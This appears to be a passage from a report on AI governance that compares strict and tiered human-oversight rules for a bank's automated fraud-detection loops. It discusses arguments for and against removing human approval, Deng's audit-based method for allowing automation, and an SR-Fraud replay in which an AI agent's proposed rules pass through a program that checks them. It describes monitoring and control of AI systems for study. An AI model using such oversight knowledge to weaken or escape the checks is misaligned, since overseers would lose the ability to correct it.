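Both the strong requirement and the tiers assume that people should have a special position. Hardoon (2026), a former chief data officer of Singapore's central bank, rejects this in *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, a column for Computer Weekly. Hardoon argues that people and AI are both fallible controllers in the same loops, and that regulators should judge both by measurable properties of the loop: whether someone can observe and correct it, whether it remains stable, whether it copes with unusual conditions, and how well it performs.

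According to Hardoon, organisations with call centres demand full transcripts, continuous checks for drift and an off switch for AI voice agents, but judge human staff handling the same calls mainly from occasional samples. Treating them equally could mean monitoring staff for fatigue, auditing them for bias and limiting their authority. Hardoon expects unions and employees to resist these measures, and acknowledges that some people would find them dehumanising.

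The column offers no data, but Anthropic's test of permission requests supports its main point. The human testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automated checker did, and Anthropic would have missed this difference if it had tested only the checker.

The same-standard argument has two gaps. First, Hardoon's properties don't include accountability, so a loop could score well on all of them and still have nobody who must explain a harmful decision or face consequences for it. Second, errors in separate loops may be connected, which a test of one bank's loop would not show. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces. If many banks rely on the same model, a single fault could affect all of them on the same day, whereas their human reviewers are less likely to fail together.

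### Competition from firms run by AI

Even a good rule may not last if it makes firms slower than their competitors. In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder Schulman said he expected AI-run companies to operate much faster than those run by people, because AI can decide faster and needs no pay or motivation. He thought the same might apply to armed forces and governments.

He proposed what he called a leash, which would require AI systems to ask for approval before any consequential action, such as firing someone or making a large transaction. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, so the AI might have to teach them the background and even quiz them. The rule would cover only some loops, but it demands more of the person than most approval steps do. Schulman called the idea deeply flawed. He expected pressure to remove the leash because it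 slows things down, and feared that regulators would use it to protect jobs that AI could do better.

In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Schulman that if one firm keeps people in its important decisions, a firm without them may overtake it, and that the same could happen between countries. Schulman replied that regulation would then have to prohibit companies with nobody in the loop. Either every country would have to agree, or the model providers would have to impose the requirement. Patel pointed out that someone would also have to define an important decision and monitor every firm.

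Schulman also replied that AI-run firms might do better most of the time but have a higher risk of a disastrous failure. Suppose an AI-run firm grows 10% a year and a firm run by people grows 5%, but the AI-run firm has a 2% chance each year of a failure that destroys it. After ten years the AI-run firm is 59% larger if it survives, but it has an 18% chance of having been destroyed by then. Competitors may see only the growth for years, and customers may bear much of the loss when the failure comes. Schulman suggested that making people liable for such losses would change the incentives.

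The competition argument is a forecast, and neither the talk nor the interview presents evidence that firms without people do better. The argument also counts more against the strict rule than the tiered one, because firms have much more to gain by evading a rule that slows every decision than one that slows only a few decisions.

### Both rules applied to the fraud system

The table compares the two rules for the bank's four loops.

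| Loop | People under the strict rule | What can still go wrong | People under the tiered rule | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A reviewer confirms the details recorded for every payment | The reviewer has no outside evidence | A manager approves what the system records and orders random audits | A fault lasts until an audit finds it |
| Deciding | A reviewer decides on all 1,000,000 payments a day | Payments wait, and reviewers approve by habit | Analysts decide uncertain cases and audit a sample of the rest | The sample misses a new kind of theft |
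| Adaptation | Someone approves every hourly threshold | The response to an attack is too slow | A manager approves a range and any change outside it | Permitted changes add up |
| Learning | A manager approves each weekly model | The model serves a goal nobody has examined | A manager approves each model, and directors set the goal | The manager compares two models with the same fault |

Payment scoring fits tier 2, since the bank can check samples but not every result. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes a way to decide which payments the bank may leave to the system:

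1. The bank divides payments by score into those to approve, those to block and an uncertain group for analysts.
2. Staff audit a random sample and wait for the true outcomes.
3. For each automated group, the bank calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate, and adds an allowance for changes since the audited payments.
4. If the total is above the bank's limit, the group goes back to analysts.

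Suppose an audit finds that at most 36% of payment blocks are mistaken. The evidence is five days old on average, and the bank assumes that the share could rise by one percentage point a day, so the true share could now be as high as 41%. If the bank's limit is 40%, the system is not allowed to block payments by itself until the evidence improves.

The allowance is necessary because past audits alone can't certify the current error rate, as Deng proves. If nothing limits how fast the outcomes can change, the same evidence is consistent with a current error rate of either 0% or 100%. The tiered rule therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly thieves change their methods. The strict rule has the same problem, because reviewers don't know the outcomes of today's payments either.

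Deng's method automated 67% to 84% of cases in tests on three financial datasets. The tests used simulated audits and did not allow for change. Including audits, people still had to review 24% to 46% of all cases. A bank with a million payments a day could probably audit a smaller share, since an audit's precision depends mainly on how many cases it covers. The bank could also follow *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* and set aside some ordinary decisions for analysts to keep them in practice.

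*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tests a system in which a mechanical check approves changes in the adaptation loop. A language model gives each payment a risk level from 1 to 5, and the system blocks levels 4 and 5. Once a week, a second AI agent studies past mistakes and proposes new rules. An ordinary program compares each proposal with known outcomes and accepts it only if the evidence is strong enough. The rules can block a payment at level 3 or release one at level 4, but can't change any other decision.

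In a replay of 16,140 past payments using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rules increased the share of fraud caught by 7.3 percentage points, while the share of payments blocked rose only from 5.97% to 6.08%. A version that saved its lessons as free text, without testing them first, blocked 14.8%. These results support the tiered rule, because a program and a narrow range kept the loop under control without a person. But the replay couldn't test how thieves would react to the new rules. Tan and colleagues also had to estimate the effect of releasing blocked payments, because nobody had observed their outcomes.

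The strict rule would add little burden here, unlike with the hourly threshold. A manager could read a short list of new rules once a week and reject any that looked unfair, such as one that blocked every payment from a poor district.

For the learning loop, the two rules are nearly the same, since a manager can approve each weekly model under either one. The tiered rule adds a separate tier 4 decision about the goal. The bank's directors would decide how many honest customers the bank may inconvenience to prevent one theft, and the system could only calculate the consequences of each choice. Under the strict rule, a manager could approve every weekly model without anyone having made that decision.

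The bank could still miss the loop between its fraud system and the system that lowers customers' credit limits. It would then be breaking the strict rule without knowing it, and under the tiered rule nobody would have graded the loop. To look for the loop, staff could check whether the honest customers identified by the telephone audits had their credit limits lowered in the following months more often than similar customers whose payments went through.
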